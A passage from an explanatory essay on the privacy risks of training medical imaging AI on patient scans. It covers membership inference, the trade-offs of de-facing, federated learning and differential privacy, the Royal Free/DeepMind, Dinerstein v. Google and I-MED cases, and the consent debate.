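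The attacker must already have the patient's record and access to the model, so the attack reveals only that the record was in the training set. This is nearly useless if the set came from everyone who visited a hospital, but if it came from cancer patients, it shows that the patient has had cancer. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle gives the example of a recovered patient whose insurer learns of her illness this way and raises her premium. The example is hypothetical, and an attacker with her full records would probably already know about the cancer. The attack is more useful to someone who has only a blood test or a single scan.

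### What the defences cost

Every hospital should remove headers and printed text from a scan before sharing it for research. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the face or anatomy shown in the scan.

Removing the face from a head scan makes matching harder, but it can reduce the accuracy of brain measurements, as Schwarz and colleagues note. A scan without the face is also useless for studying a tumour of the jaw. *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* reports that software still matched about 30% of faces after they were removed, but argues that nobody has shown this would identify a person within a large population. That is a fair argument against restricting access to every brain scan. However, *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* says that the folds of the brain are probably distinctive too, and that complete de-identification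 is unlikely to be possible.

Researchers can also slightly distort the anatomy in an image to hide the patient's identity. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* describes a method that lowered a matching program's score on chest X-rays from 0.818 to 0.577, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It is difficult to change a patient's ribs enough to prevent a match without changing anything a doctor needs to see.

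In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own images and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server, which combines them. This avoids creating a single archive of scans that hackers could steal, and *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* describes a way to keep each hospital's adjustments hidden from the server. But the finished model is still trained on every patient's images, and Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against their attack.

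*Differential privacy* does protect against it, by limiting how much any one image can affect the model. During training, the developer caps each image's influence and adds random noise. Formally, if D and D′ are two training sets that differ by one image, M is the training process and S is any set of models it might produce, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that the lung patient's scan was in the training set. Leaving δ aside, if ε is 1, the model can raise that estimate to 2.7% at most. If ε is 10, the limit is above 99%. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, so a budget of 10 may still protect her, but the evidence for that comes from experiments rather than from the formula.

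The noise makes diagnosis less accurate. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained models on 591,884 chest X-rays and scored each model by how often it ranked an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. With ε at 1 or below, the score fell by 17.8 points for models first trained on labelled everyday photographs, and by 5.1 points, to 82.1%, for models first trained on other chest X-rays.

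The loss was smaller, but the patients in those other X-rays had no such protection. When the researchers protected them as well, the score was 77.2%, about 10 points below the best model without privacy protection. TUM quotes one of Knolle's co-authors as saying that differential privacy does not affect the model's calculations, but that seems too optimistic.

Weaker privacy protection reduces accuracy less. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, found that models often remain clinically acceptable with a privacy budget of about 10. Models did worse on skin images than on most others. In one study, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at a budget of 10, and to about 43% at a budget of 3. Several studies also found that the noise widened the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. People with rare conditions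 may therefore have to choose between a model that puts their privacy at risk and one that diagnoses them badly. Hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

*Secure research environments*, which the European Health Data Space will require, let researchers study full-quality scans without downloading them. The operator can record what the researchers do. This makes research slower and more expensive, and someone has to check everything that researchers take out. A trained model is hard to check because it may contain copies of patients' images. Secure environments therefore work best when combined with limits on who can use the finished model or with some differential privacy.

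### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust in London, began sharing the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that used a standard formula, not AI, to warn doctors when blood tests suggested a sudden kidney injury. The records went back five years and could reveal details such as HIV infections, overdoses and abortions.

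The trust relied on *implied consent* for direct care, the idea that a patient who accepts treatment also accepts that the people treating her will share what they need to know. It allows a radiologist to see her scan without asking her. But most of the 1.6 million people did not have a kidney injury, and DeepMind was using the records to test whether the app was safe. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian for health and care in England, concluded that testing was not direct care, so implied consent did not cover it.

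In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. The trust had not told patients enough about this use of their records, which they would not reasonably have expected. The regulator did not fine the trust or stop it from using the app, but required it to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit. The ruling was against the trust, which legally controlled the data, not DeepMind.

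A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The claim failed because it could rely only on facts true of every patient in the group, and some had only trivial information in their records or had made it public themselves. Nobody received compensation, although the regulator had found that the trust acted unlawfully.

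### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google the records of adult patients treated from 2010 to 2016 so that Google could train models to predict events such as readmission. The university removed names but kept the dates of care, along with doctors' notes that it said it had de-identified. HIPAA allows researchers to receive dates if they sign an agreement about how they will use the data. Google signed one that forbade it to identify anyone. The university received a licence to use the resulting models.

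Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in 2015, sued in 2019. He argued that Google was unusually able to identify him because it could compare the dates of his visits with location data from his phone. He also argued that the university had in effect sold his records in exchange for the licence.

The federal district court dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on different grounds, finding that Dinerstein lacked *standing*, the right to bring a case. He had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, so he had shown no concrete harm. HIPAA itself does not let patients sue.

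The decision follows ordinary US rules on standing, but those rules are poorly suited to this kind of harm. A patient can sue only after someone has identified her, and whoever identifies her has good reason not to tell her. The court also did not decide whether the hospital should have asked its patients first.

### The I-MED dispute

Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED, Australia's largest radiology provider, shared just under 30 million patient studies with Annalise.ai, a company it had set up with the AI developer Harrison.ai. At its current rate, I-MED would take roughly five years to carry out that many studies. Patients were not told and did not consent. After journalists reported this in September 2024, angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED, according to the University of Wollongong's *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*. In a leaked email described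 by Workplace Privacy Report, Harrison.ai said I-MED was responsible for complying with privacy rules.

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, closed its inquiries into I-MED in 2025 without taking action. Its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* concludes that the scans were no longer personal information, so the rules on notice and consent did not apply. I-MED had scrambled names and numbers, shifted dates, grouped unusual values together and blanked out text on and near the edges of images. Its contract barred Annalise.ai from identifying anyone or passing the data on, and required secure storage. The process missed a very small number of personal details, which the companies deleted or de-identified.

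None of the steps in the report removes a face from a head scan or changes the shape of a ribcage. Given the matching studies, some of the scans are surely still identifiable in principle. The regulator's test was whether identification was realistic in the circumstances, and a locked system and a strict contract make it much less likely. The decision is defensible as long as the scans stay in that system. The contract would not bind a hacker who copied them, and the files could then become personal information again.

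### Consent and the duty to future patients

Many patients would say that the regulator answered the wrong question. They told a doctor about a cough in confidence, and a company used the resulting scans to build a product. On this view, a patient should decide whether her scan is used this way even if nobody could trace it to her, because she may object to the purpose or to who profits from it. Consent also matters more for training than for most uses of data because training is hard to undo. A company can delete a scan from its server, but removing the scan's influence from a finished model may require retraining it.

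Those who take the opposing view point out that a patient's own diagnosis depends on earlier patients' scans. In 2020 a group of Stanford radiologists and ethicists, including David Larson and Curtis Langlotz, argued that once a scan has served its purpose in a patient's care, it should become a kind of public good to benefit future patients. They held that nobody should sell it for profit or give one company exclusive access, and that everyone who handles it must protect it. If those conditions are met, they argued, there is no need to ask each patient for consent. Other ethicists appeal to a duty of *easy rescue*, which says that if you can help to save someone with almost no sacrifice, you should.

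Asking every patient for consent would also make the models worse. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients have had a rare tumour. If the hospital writes to them all and 30% agree, the developer gets 30 scans. If the hospital instead includes everyone who doesn't object, and 5% object, the developer gets 95. People who reply to letters also tend to differ from those who don't, so the model may work less well for patients who are poor, very ill or can't read the letter's language.

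This is a strong argument, but some patients face more risk than others. Knolle and colleagues found that people from small groups, including some with unusual findings, are often the most exposed. Developers also need these people's scans the most. A duty of easy rescue is harder to defend when helping others puts a person at real risk, unless the developer first reduces that risk.

An opt-out also works only if patients know about it. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies, but few people read such policies. When patients do hear about a plan they distrust, many opt out. More than a million people in England did so in one month of 2021, after the government announced a new collection of family doctors' records. Many opt-outs, including England's, also do not cover data that an organisation has already made anonymous, which is how I-MED's regulator classified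 the company's data.

The two positions are closer if the rule depends on how widely an image will be shared. An opt-out seems enough when researchers study scans in a secure environment, a public body can refuse them access, and patients have had a plain notice in time to object. Publishing scans on the internet should require the patient's explicit consent, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A transfer to a private company falls between these two cases. I-MED's safeguards were good, but it could have notified patients at the time of the scan, at very little cost, and let them refuse.

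### "Anonymous and non-traceable"

The WMA demands "anonymous and non-traceable" data where patients cannot refuse AI. A hospital cannot meet this demand for a scan it uses to diagnose a patient, so the more charitable reading is that the demand applies to copies used for other purposes.

The evidence suggests that patient images used to train AI cannot be kept fully private. The ribs and lungs in a chest X-ray can identify the patient, but removing them would make the image useless for training. Software can blur faces and add noise, but no current method keeps a detailed scan fully useful while guaranteeing that it can't be matched to another scan of the same person.

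Making patient images fully untraceable would also conflict with other WMA aims. The same statement gives patients a right to request the removal of their data from AI systems where feasible, but nobody can remove a patient's scan without knowing which one it is. Developers also need to learn later whether a nodule turned out to be cancer, and a hospital that discovers a missed tumour in a research scan should be able to warn the patient. All of these require someone trustworthy to keep the key that links scans to patients.

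Elsewhere the WMA asks for anonymisation only "where feasible". This standard is more realistic and close to what the law requires. HIPAA allows a very small risk of re-identification, and Australia allows a very low one. A hospital that promises patients anonymity promises too much. It could truthfully say that it has removed their names, that identifying them would be difficult and against the rules, and that it will tell them if someone identifies them.

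A physician's review cannot protect a copy of an image that has already left the hospital, because she has authority only over the software's output and the privacy risk comes from the data put into it. Even if I-MED's radiologists had read all of those studies without error, it would not have affected the transfer to Annalise.ai.

The people who negotiate the hospital's contract with the company can protect the company's copy of each scan, but they have to do so before the first scan leaves the hospital. They can require the company to delete each scan after analysing it, forbid it to train on the scans without separate permission, and insist on the right to inspect its systems.
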